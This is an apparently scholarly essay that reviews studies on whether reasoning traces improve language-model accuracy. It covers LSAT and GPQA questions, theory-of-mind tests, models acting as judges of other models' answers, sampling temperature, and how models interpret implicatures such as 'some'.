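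Turning thinking on raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension. This resembles the 2024 pattern, but the model had little room to improve on reading. With thinking off, it missed 10 of the 404 reading questions and 38 of the 633 logical reasoning questions. Thinking corrected 5 of the reading errors and 28 of the logical reasoning errors, but introduced a few new errors in each group. GPT-5 gained 2.7 points on reading, so newer models can benefit from thinking there too.

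The size of the overall gain is uncertain. In another experiment, Ku drew five answers to each question from each model with thinking on. Claude Opus 4's first answers were correct on 93.5% of the 77 questions, down from 98.7% in the run shown above. On the 1,037 questions, first answers scored 97.3% for GPT-5 and 97.1% for Claude Opus 4. It is unclear why these scores were lower, but using them would reduce the overall gain on the larger set from 3.4 to 1.8 points for GPT-5 and from 2.5 to 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.

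It is also unclear how much reasoning remained when thinking was "off". Ku set thinking to "disabled" for Claude Opus 4 and reasoning effort to "none" for GPT-5, but the GPT-5 setting may not have removed all of the hidden reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) also tested GPT-5 in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, and report that Claude was the only model they tested whose thinking they could turn off entirely.

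A model can reason in its visible reply whether thinking is on or off. The prompt used for the thinking-on scores just asked for the answer and set no length limit, and the thinking-off runs probably used the same prompt. On the playing-card question, Claude Opus 4 went through all five options in its trace and then again in its reply. With thinking off, it may well have reasoned in the reply instead, as the models that Lei and colleagues tested often did. If so, the LSAT gain measures what a separate trace adds to ordinary written reasoning, and the gain over replying with only a letter could be larger.

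Writing a trace does not guarantee high accuracy. Two small models trained to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote traces in the same format but scored only 53–63% on the two sets. On the playing-card question, the 7-billion-parameter model missed the gap between playing cards and paper currency and chose the option saying that playing cards were unavailable in Massachusetts before 1690.

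### Asking a model to think when it already does

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning by changing the prompt and leaving the model's settings alone. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Several of the models that Sprague and colleagues tested had scored close to 25% on GPQA with or without a trace, which is what guessing gives with four options. The newer models that Meincke and colleagues tested did well enough for the comparison to be informative.

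One prompt read "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Another read "Think step by step." Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The repetition made it possible to measure both average accuracy and how many questions a model got right every time.

Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But the share of questions answered correctly all 25 times fell for three of the five models, including a 17.2-point drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o.

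Average accuracy can rise while perfect consistency falls because writing a reasoning trace gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly when answering directly, but only 95% of the time with a trace. Its accuracy on that question falls by only 5 points, but its chance of answering correctly 25 times in a row falls from 100% to 28%. If reasoning also raises its accuracy on a hard question from 20% to 60%, its average accuracy over the two questions rises from 60% to 77.5%.

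The step-by-step prompt changed the accuracy of the three reasoning models much less. It raised the average by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made their replies take 20–80% longer.

A reasoning model like o4-mini writes a hidden trace before its visible reply, even when prompted to answer directly. The experiment therefore measures what an extra instruction adds to the reasoning that the model already does, and the small differences do not show that reasoning itself contributes little. To measure that contribution, an evaluator has to switch the reasoning off.

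Ku tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on a single set of 1,037 questions. Turning thinking off lowered their scores by 3.4 and 2.5 points respectively, but changing the prompt with thinking on made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with a plain prompt, 98.6% with one that called for careful step-by-step analysis, and 98.6% with one that called for only a letter. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8% with the same prompts.

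Meincke and colleagues also tested models with no instruction about how to answer, and many wrote a short piece of reasoning anyway. Adding a request to think step by step had little effect on these models. The benefit of the request has shrunk partly because models now reason before answering by default.

### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it with stories in which a character misses an important event. In one story, Sophia puts a pepper in a blue bottle and leaves the room, and then Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry. "Where is the pepper now?" is a zeroth-order question, "Where does Sophia think it is?" is first-order, and "Where does Jacob think Sophia thinks it is?" is second-order.

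Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, concluded that reasoning models have no consistent advantage on theory-of-mind tests and that long reasoning often hurts accuracy. They ran nine models on three benchmarks, at temperature zero where they could set it. HiToM has stories like the one about the pepper, with questions up to the fourth order. ToMATO asks about the mental states of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

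Several of the comparisons are between separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The two Qwen3 models allow a more controlled comparison because each can run with reasoning on or off.

| | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

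The HiToM losses may be due to a limit on output length rather than to weak theory of mind. Gong and colleagues capped each output at 2,048 tokens, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peaked at that length. Many of these errors may therefore be traces that reached the cap before the model answered, like the unfinished traces that lowered one Qwen model's GSM8K score in the experiments by Ariel and colleagues.

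A second experiment supports this reading. Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, so reasoning now raised the score by almost 15 points instead of lowering it by 7.7. Stopping the trace early guarantees an answer to score. Gong and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that moderate reasoning is better than long reasoning, which may also be true.

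The cap could also explain some of Gong and colleagues' other results. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest, as we would expect if the cap applied to its hidden trace. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% when they removed the answer options, which can number 15 in HiToM. They argue that the options had led the model to look for a match instead of working out the answer, and they print a trace in which it seems to do this. Going through 15 options also uses a lot of tokens, so both the matching and the cap may have lowered the score.

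On ToMATO, the losses were smaller, and long outputs were less clearly associated with errors. With the best token limit, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8%, compared with 73.2% without reasoning. In one example question, the model must choose how Liam feels when he tells a friend that he can see something is wrong, and the four answers describe slightly different mixtures of worry and frustration. On the current evidence, reasoning does not help the Qwen models with such questions.

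Gong and colleagues also compared which HiToM questions Qwen3-32B got right in each mode. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, it got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. They see this as a sign that the two modes have complementary strengths. The split of 49 to 39 is weak evidence that either mode is better (p is about 0.34 by McNemar's test). On the LSAT, by contrast, thinking corrected many errors and introduced few. When a model is right less than half the time, many of its correct answers may be lucky, and luck would produce a split like this even if neither mode had a special strength.

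### Steadier answers or new inferences

De Haan and colleagues view reasoning more favourably. They argue that it makes models more robust, meaning that they more reliably find solutions they could already reach, but that it does not give them new ways of thinking about other minds.

Several models took a set of classic psychological tests. Claude scored perfectly on the standard false-belief stories with thinking on or off. On a harder test with several layers of belief, it scored 100% with thinking on and 92% with it off. The gap was larger on new stories modelled on those in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), in which small changes to well-known stories made a model fail. Claude's published scores on the 14 new items add up to 10 points with thinking on and 7 with it off.

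One altered story shows what De Haan and colleagues mean by robustness. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the box and written the label. They infer that the model had the ability but did not reliably use it.

The story fits both interpretations equally well. The follow-up question let Claude write out the relevant facts before settling on an answer, much as a trace would have. The correction shows that Claude could reach the right answer in writing, but not that this answer was already the most likely one without any writing, which we would need to know to call the gain sharpening.

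De Haan and colleagues also rely on published results from FANToM, a benchmark of conversations in which some characters miss part of what was said. Its strictest score requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did this 11.1% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 37.9% and o1-preview 44.4%. They take the large gap as a sign that the reasoning models are more consistent. However, all-or-nothing scoring makes improvements look larger. If a conversation has ten questions and errors are independent, a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right will get all ten right 11% of the time, while one with a 90% chance will do so 35% of the time. We can't tell from the score whether the extra correct answers came from consistency or from better inference.

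Results on another benchmark they cite are evidence against robustness. It uses reworded stories in which the character has either a false belief or a true one. As o3-mini went from low to high effort, its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64.0%. The extra reasoning seems to have made the model more inclined to treat every story as a false-belief story. With more effort, the larger o1 instead improved on true-belief stories and hardly changed on false-belief ones.

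Claude made a similar mistake in one of the altered stories. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he should look at the suitcase. In its trace, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. No model scored any points on this item, with or without thinking. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving it requires picturing the scene. A simpler possibility is that the models matched the story to a familiar kind and gave the usual answer, in which case a longer trace would only add more justification for that answer.

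*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on stories with small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Models trained on example answers lost 17.1 and 14.1 points in the two published comparisons, while models trained with reinforcement learning lost 7.9 and 4.7. This suggests that the second group's answers depended more on the facts that determine the correct answer. But the experiment compares two kinds of training, so it can't show how much of the difference came from writing a reasoning trace.

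It is also uncertain whether models need a mechanism specific to reasoning about other minds to pass simple false-belief tests. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that two models solved such tasks with a general mechanism for detecting divergence. The researchers leave open whether the models also represent mental states as such.

The theory-of-mind studies do not show that reasoning produces new kinds of inference, and they only partly support the idea that it makes answers steadier. This is partly because "steadier" can mean two things. De Haan and colleagues mostly mean that a model still answers correctly when a story is changed. Meincke and colleagues measured whether a model answers the same question correctly every time, and by that standard reasoning traces made some models less steady even as their average accuracy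 rose.

The LSAT results are the strongest evidence here that thinking improves accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they too leave open why it does. Claude Opus 4 got 28 logical reasoning questions right only with thinking on. It may have noticed something while reasoning that it would otherwise have missed, or it may have already favoured the right option and sampled a wrong one by chance in its single answer with thinking off. Sampling many single-letter answers to each question with thinking off would show how often the second explanation is correct.

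## Grading other models' answers: judges that reason and judges that do not

Developers use judge models to compare versions of a chatbot, select training data and check the work of other programs, often over many thousands of answers. Writing a reasoning trace for every verdict takes extra compute, so developers need to know whether it improves the verdicts. Grading also lets researchers measure how sure a model is before it reasons, which the LSAT and theory-of-mind studies rarely did. A grade is usually a single token, so researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to each possible grade or sample the grade many times.

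### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

A judge model can score answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 9, or read two answers and choose the better one. Researchers can test both methods on the same pairs of answers, treating the higher-scoring answer as the choice when the judge gives scores, and count how often the judge agrees with a reference label. People usually provide the label for open-ended questions, but for mathematics and programming it can be based on which answer is correct.

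Most of the evidence below uses RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming. A common scoring rule gives the judge one point for choosing the labelled answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%. Judges sometimes favour the answer they read first, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders.

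The label also depends on what the judge should value. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a Facebook headline advertising a $500,000 home in Seattle. One answer is a blunt seven-word headline, and the other surrounds its headline with several sentences of explanation. The short answer scores higher in total, 10 to 8, but the long one scores higher for helpfulness, 2 to 0. A judge can agree with the label only if it applies the same standard as the people who set it.

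### The same judge with thinking on and off

The clearest evidence in favour of reasoning comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off, using the same weights and prompt content in both modes, and showed every pair of answers in both orders. They set the temperature to 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, as Qwen recommends.

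| Average over four categories | Thinking off | Off, several verdicts combined | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9% | 53.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 80.0% | 89.7% |

Thinking added 10 to 11 points at every model size. Combining several direct verdicts on each pair added less than 2 points (middle column), though it took three times as much computation as a single verdict. It should have helped more if the direct verdicts were wrong mainly because of random variation in sampling.

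A majority vote over three verdicts is a weak test of this, however. In the earlier example of 100 two-option questions, where greedy decoding raised accuracy from 52% to 60%, such a vote would raise it only to 53%. The sampling settings are better evidence. When the judge answered without thinking, it drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. If it put at least 80% on one verdict, it always gave that verdict, so unlucky draws could have lowered accuracy only on pairs where it was quite unsure.

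Thinking also made the verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. On a sample of RewardBench pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders 83.4% of the time without thinking and 91.3% with it. In the Reasoning category, the figures were 76.4% and 96.4%. When the verdict changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so these pairs account for about 12 of the 23 percentage points that the judge lost in that category without thinking, and about 2 of the 4 it lost with thinking. About half of the 19-point gain therefore came from fewer order-dependent verdicts, and the rest from fewer pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders.

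Some of those changes of verdict may have been due to sampling noise. But a judge that favours the first answer it reads will do so even under greedy decoding, so it has to compare the content of the answers to avoid that error.

### Reasoning models and their siblings

Huang and colleagues tested larger models, comparing four reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same base or series, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Differences in training may therefore account for part of any gain.

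Each figure below is the reasoning model's score minus the score of its non-reasoning sibling. JudgeBench contains hard pairs of answers, one of which is verifiably correct. LLMBar tests whether a judge can identify which answer followed the instruction. BiasBench tests whether superficial qualities such as length mislead the judge, and a higher score means less bias.

| Difference in points | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
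| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | +1.4 | −3.7 | +2.5 | −16.3 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B | +1.7 | +19.4 | +11.6 | −15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking and instruct | +2.1 | +9.9 | +23.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, thinking and instruct | +3.9 | +3.0 | +13.0 | −5.0 |

The RewardBench gains are much smaller than the 10 points that Jayarao and colleagues found, partly because the non-reasoning models already scored 89–90%. On the harder pairs in JudgeBench, three of the four reasoning models scored 3 to 19 points higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors on knowledge questions.

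All four reasoning models did worse on BiasBench. The scores are consistent with a set of 80 questions, so the two smaller losses would be three or four questions each and could be chance. The larger losses, of 12 and 13 questions, are less likely to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges go through a list of criteria and give credit for each, which rewards answers that look thorough.

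Jayarao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair, their 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts 83.5% of the time with thinking and 73.9% without. But they used only questions with verifiable answers. A judge that solves such a question can use its solution to detect that a long answer is wrong, but it has nothing comparable to check against on an open-ended question.

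The bias is also fairly easy to correct. Huang and colleagues had the judge write an evaluation plan before reading the answers closely, and combined that plan with criteria they had written for each type of problem. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score on BiasBench from 65.0% to 97.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 81.3% to 98.8%. R1 reached only 81.3% when it wrote the whole plan itself. So the judges could apply the right standard when they had it, but they did not reliably find it by reasoning alone.

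### What a single trace discards

When a judge gives a score, most evaluators record only the score itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also used the probabilities that the model assigned to the other scores. If pₖ is the probability of score k, the mean score is

m = Σₖ k · pₖ.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose that a judge scores two answers without writing a trace and gives these probabilities:

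| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7.3 |
| Worse answer | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.7 |

The most probable score is 7 for both answers, so greedy decoding produces a tie and earns half a point. Comparing the mean scores picks the better answer, because the means reflect a slight difference in the judge's score probabilities that greedy decoding discards.

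Suppose the judge now writes a trace before each score, and the traces add no information. For the better answer, 10% of traces end in a 6, 50% in a 7 and 40% in an 8. After each trace the judge puts all its probability on a single score, so taking the mean no longer helps. With one trace per answer, the better answer wins 56% of the time, the worse one wins 11% of the time and the rest are ties, for an expected accuracy of 72.5%. Averaging the scores from ten traces per answer would recover most of the lost information and pick the better answer about 98% of the time.

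In the earlier notation, the mean computed without a trace uses the distribution p(a | x). The mean computed after one trace uses p(a | x, r), which depends on what that trace contains. Only an average over many traces approximates P(a | x), the full distribution of reasoned answers.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with and without an instruction to explain briefly before giving a verdict. None of these were reasoning models, so the comparison keeps the model the same but covers only short reasoning. The models generated one explanation per prompt, using greedy decoding. When GPT-4o scored the answers in RewardBench pairs one at a time, explaining first reduced the typical spread of its scores from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on a 9-point scale.

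The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers used the mean of the judge's distribution.

| | Scoring, with explanation | Scoring, without | Choosing, with explanation | Choosing, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

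For the three smaller models, the explanation lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points when these models scored answers separately. Wang and colleagues also had each judge score both answers in a single prompt. Across both ways of scoring, all four models, the four RewardBench categories and a second benchmark, MT-Bench, the judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

The advantage is much less clear for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four. When it scored answers separately, it did better with the explanation in three of the five comparisons. The result also depends on how the evaluator reads the score. If the evaluator takes only the most probable score, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench is 85.1% with an explanation and 84.0% without. If it takes the mean, accuracy is higher without an explanation.

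Most of the improvement from using the mean score instead of the most probable score comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o graded without an explanation, its most probable scores were tied for 17% of RewardBench pairs. A tie counts as half correct, while the mean picked the right answer for 72% of those pairs. This adds about 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy, close to the full rise from 84.0% to 88.0%.

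Choosing between two answers gave nearly the opposite result. All three smaller models did better on both benchmarks when they wrote an explanation. GPT-4o did better with an explanation on MT-Bench but without one on RewardBench. Prometheus-2 had the most extreme result, falling from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it had to choose without explaining. Guessing would score 50%, so the lack of reasoning cannot fully account for the drop. Its developers trained it specifically for grading, and its official prompt asks for written feedback before the verdict, so it may handle the verdict-only format badly.

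These results show that a single score given after one short explanation can carry less information than the judge's initial distribution over scores, but they do not show that reasoning itself removes information. Averaging the scores from many reasoning traces might do better than either, but it would take far more compute than reading the probabilities from a single direct answer.

### Judges at different temperatures

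Li and colleagues ran the most extensive test of temperature in grading. They used 500 questions, each with two chatbot answers. People had labelled the better answer for the 350 questions from MT-Bench, and GPT-5.4 labelled it for the 150 from MMLU-Pro. Two non-reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, judged every pair at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3. They gave either a verdict alone or a brief explanation followed by a verdict, and repeated each judgement ten times.

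Their agreement rate counts a verdict only if it is readable and matches the label. Ties are a possible label, so random guessing would score about a third. Consistency is the share of consecutive runs on the same question that gave the same verdict. These are the results for choosing between two answers on the questions with human labels:

| | T = 0.01 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
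| **Agreement** | | | |
| Gemma, direct | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma, with explanation | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen, direct | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, with explanation | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| **Consistency** | | | |
| Gemma, direct | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma, with explanation | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen, direct | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen, with explanation | 94% | 90% | 66% |

Agreement changed by a point at most between temperatures of 0.01 and 1, and the explanation lowered it by 2 or 3 points throughout. The direct verdicts hardly changed because they were already consistent at T = 1. If two of Gemma's runs at that temperature disagree only 1% of the time, each run differs from the judge's most common verdict about 0.5% of the time, so greedy decoding could change accuracy by roughly half a point at most.

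Direct scores were less stable. When Gemma scored each answer from 1 to 10, consistency on the human-labelled questions fell from 98% at T = 0.01 to 87% at T = 1, but agreement fell by only one percentage point. Consistency probably fell because neighbouring scores have similar probabilities, and one changed score can reverse the order of two answers or create a tie.

At the lowest temperature, the direct verdict matched or beat the explained one in 11 of 12 comparisons across both models, both sets of questions and three ways of judging. Unreadable verdicts explain part of this result, so it is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems. When Qwen explained its choices on the MMLU-Pro questions, 25% of its outputs were unreadable, and each counted as a disagreement. Its agreement rate was 55% with an explanation and 58% without. Among readable outputs, it agreed with the label about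 73% of the time with an explanation. The 55% therefore reflects formatting as well as judgement, though 73% probably overstates Qwen's agreement rate because the unreadable outputs may have come from harder questions.

Gemma's results don't have this problem, because nearly all of its outputs at low temperature were readable. On the whole, a brief explanation slightly reduced Gemma's agreement with the labels. Direct verdicts agreed with the labels more often in four of the six comparisons and equally often in one. In the sixth, which scored answers to the MMLU-Pro questions one at a time, an explanation raised agreement from 56% to 64%.

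At a temperature of 3, the share of Qwen's outputs on the human-labelled questions that were unreadable rose to 37% when it explained its choices, compared with 7% when it gave direct verdicts. A longer output has more places where a high temperature can break the required format.

Li and colleagues also used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of temperature from that of the model, prompt and type of judging. Comparing averages would have isolated the effect too, because they ran every question at every temperature in every condition. Temperatures of 1.5 and above lowered agreement by 1 to 3 points and consistency by 10 to 17 points, and raised the rate of unreadable outputs by 1 to 9 points. They recommend several runs with different random seeds when the temperature is high, and suggest that a vote over these runs may be more robust than one run at a low temperature.

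### A judge whose thinking may not have been off

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentJudgeBench* that neither reasoning nor temperature makes a noticeable difference. Their judges grade plans for using software tools. In one task, a person asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is abnormal given their usual spending. The correct plan calls one tool to check the timing, another to check the amount and a third to combine the results.

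The judge gives each plan four marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, for the choice of tools, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request the plan covers. A program computes reference marks by comparing the plan with a verified one. If the program's mark is p and the judge's mark is ℓ, their agreement is 1 − |p − ℓ|, and the alignment score is the average agreement over all marks.

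One model's plan for the purchase checked the amount before the timing. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave it full marks for order because the two checks do not depend on each other. The program gave it 0.33 because only the last of the three calls matched its position in the verified plan. The judge and the program agreed on the other three marks, so the alignment was (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1)/4, or about 83%. The judge's reasoning was sound, and more reasoning would not have brought its mark for order closer to the program's.

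Verma and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge plans from four models at three levels of difficulty, with thinking on and off, and with and without the verified plan in the prompt. Thinking raised alignment by 0.11 points on average when the prompt included the verified plan. Without that plan, the average difference was −0.03 points. None of the 24 differences exceeded 0.3 points.

The differences are this small partly because the measure leaves little room for improvement. The judge is prompted to give full marks unless there is a clear violation. A rule that gives every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average reference mark, because a plan with reference mark p would score 1 − |p − 1| = p. The table compares this rule with QwQ-32B on the hardest requests.

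| Plans written by | Full marks for every plan | QwQ-32B without the verified plan | QwQ-32B with the verified plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.7% | 77.2% |

Without the verified plan, the judge did no better than the rule on plans from Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of these models. Nearly all the verdicts were "full marks", so reasoning was unlikely to make much difference. But thinking also changed alignment by only 0.3 points on SmolLM3-3B's plans when the judge could see the verified plan. A lack of room for reasoning to change the verdicts cannot explain that result, because the judge was almost 12 points better than the rule there.

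The other possible reason is that thinking was never off. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model with no documented switch for turning its reasoning off. Verma and colleagues ran it in vLLM, a program for serving language models, with "enable_thinking" set to true. They don't explain how they produced the "off" condition, though the obvious way would be to set this switch to false. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes the switch for the Qwen3 series but gives none for QwQ-32B. According to the same page, vLLM discards the setting when a model's prompt template does not define it, as with DeepSeek-R1. The developer's page for *QwQ-32B* states that the standard template automatically opens the reasoning section.

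If the researchers relied on that setting, both conditions may have included full reasoning traces, and the differences of up to 0.3 points would then be noise between two runs of the same experiment. This is an inference, since they could have used a modified template or inserted an empty reasoning section. Comparing output lengths would show whether the two conditions really differed. Until someone checks this, the result is poor evidence that reasoning is useless for this task, or for Verma and colleagues' conclusion that QwQ-32B owes its accuracy as a judge to its training and not to its traces.

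Their temperature results do not depend on this switch. They ran Qwen3-32B as a judge of the Llama 3.3 70B plans at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Alignment varied by at most 0.6 points at any difficulty, and was usually slightly lower at a temperature of 1. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the Llama 3.1 8B plans and was given the verified plan, alignment varied by at most 0.25 points. Li and colleagues found similarly small changes in the same range, although verdicts that are mostly full marks would be stable at almost any moderate temperature.

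Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Qwen3-32B's alignment was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with a prompt that defined each of the four marks than with one that asked for a free assessment. When QwQ-32B judged the SmolLM3-3B plans, the detailed prompt was 3.9 points better on easy requests but 0.8 points worse on hard ones.

### Which grading tasks gain from reasoning

The RewardBench categories help explain why some judges gain a lot from reasoning and others gain nothing. Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B two kinds of help as alternatives to thinking: a rubric, which is a short list of grading criteria for the type of question, and a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model.

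| Qwen3-4B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Off, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Thinking on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

In the Chat category, the direct verdict was right 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In Reasoning, where the judge can work through the problem and find the mistake, thinking raised accuracy by 19 points. A rubric added only about one point there, because knowing how to grade a proof or a program does not reveal where the error is. Seeing a reference answer gave the judge some of the benefit of solving the problem, but it raised accuracy less than half as much as thinking did.

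The Safety category is different because the judge has to know the policy on when a chatbot should refuse a request and what a good refusal looks like. Writing that policy into the prompt added 11 points, whereas thinking added fewer than 4. The judge can apply a standard by reasoning, but it cannot work out from the two answers alone which standard the labellers used. The BiasBench results also fit this explanation, since the largest improvements came when researchers supplied some of the criteria.

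Even when a task gives the judge something to check, reasoning does not help if the trace is too short or too poor to check it. In the same Reasoning category where thinking helped Qwen3-4B so much, a brief explanation lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers separately and Wang and colleagues took the mean. Qwen3 models are trained in long reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B is not, but the models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from trace length.

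A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it chooses between answers or scores them. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between two answers in the Reasoning category, a brief explanation raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3%. But it reached 87.6% with no explanation when it scored both answers in the same prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores act as an intermediate step, since the judge assesses each answer before the two are compared. The other two small models showed the same pattern. When an explanation helps a weak judge choose, much of the gain may therefore come from splitting the comparison into parts, which two scores can do with fewer tokens.

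## Judgements with more than one defensible answer: speaker's meaning, morals and values

Every experiment described so far scored answers against a key or a label. Some questions have no such key, because a careful person could defend more than one answer. Researchers can still measure whether reasoning changes a model's answers to these questions, but a change may not be an improvement.

### Two readings of "some"

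When a speaker says "Some boys play", most listeners conclude that not all of them do, because the speaker would probably have said "all" if they all did. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. It doesn't follow logically from the sentence, which would still be true if every boy played. "Or" often prompts one too, as when "She plays chess or tennis" suggests that she doesn't play both.

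The literal reading includes only what the words entail, and the pragmatic reading adds the implicature. Which is better depends on facts outside the sentence. A teacher who has marked every exam and says that some students passed almost certainly means that others failed, but a student who says the same after hearing from only three classmates may not mean that.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied whether models choose the literal or the pragmatic reading of a sentence as they think for longer. Theories of human understanding make opposite predictions. If drawing an implicature takes effort, more thinking should produce more pragmatic readings, but if implicatures arise by default and listeners cancel them when they check the literal meaning, more thinking could produce fewer. Some experiments with people support the first view. Adults who reject "Some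 elephants are mammals" take longer than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure, although other researchers contest this evidence.

### One model, different amounts of thinking

Kou and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and varied the amount of reasoning. They turned reasoning off, cut it short after a set number of tokens, or let it end naturally, with a safety limit of 8,192 tokens. If a model had no setting to turn reasoning off, they inserted an empty reasoning section. If a model had effort levels, they compared the lowest with the highest.

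The study covered 40 open-weight models and seven closed ones. The open models answered with three random seeds per condition, always at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature therefore can't explain the differences between conditions, but the study can't show whether those differences would hold at another temperature.

In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy." The model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy." A "yes" reflects the pragmatic reading and a "no" the literal one.

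The simplest measure is the share of answers that take the pragmatic reading. Kou and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't require sampling a final answer. After a trace r on question x, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and compared the probabilities it gave to the two options:

L = log [ p(pragmatic | x, r) / p(literal | x, r) ].

This is called the log-odds. L is positive when the model gives the pragmatic answer a higher probability than the literal one, and negative when the literal answer is more probable. Its distance from zero shows how strong the preference is, which a single sampled answer would not show. The trace is still sampled at random, so L can vary between traces. With an empty trace, L compares the probabilities of the two direct answers.

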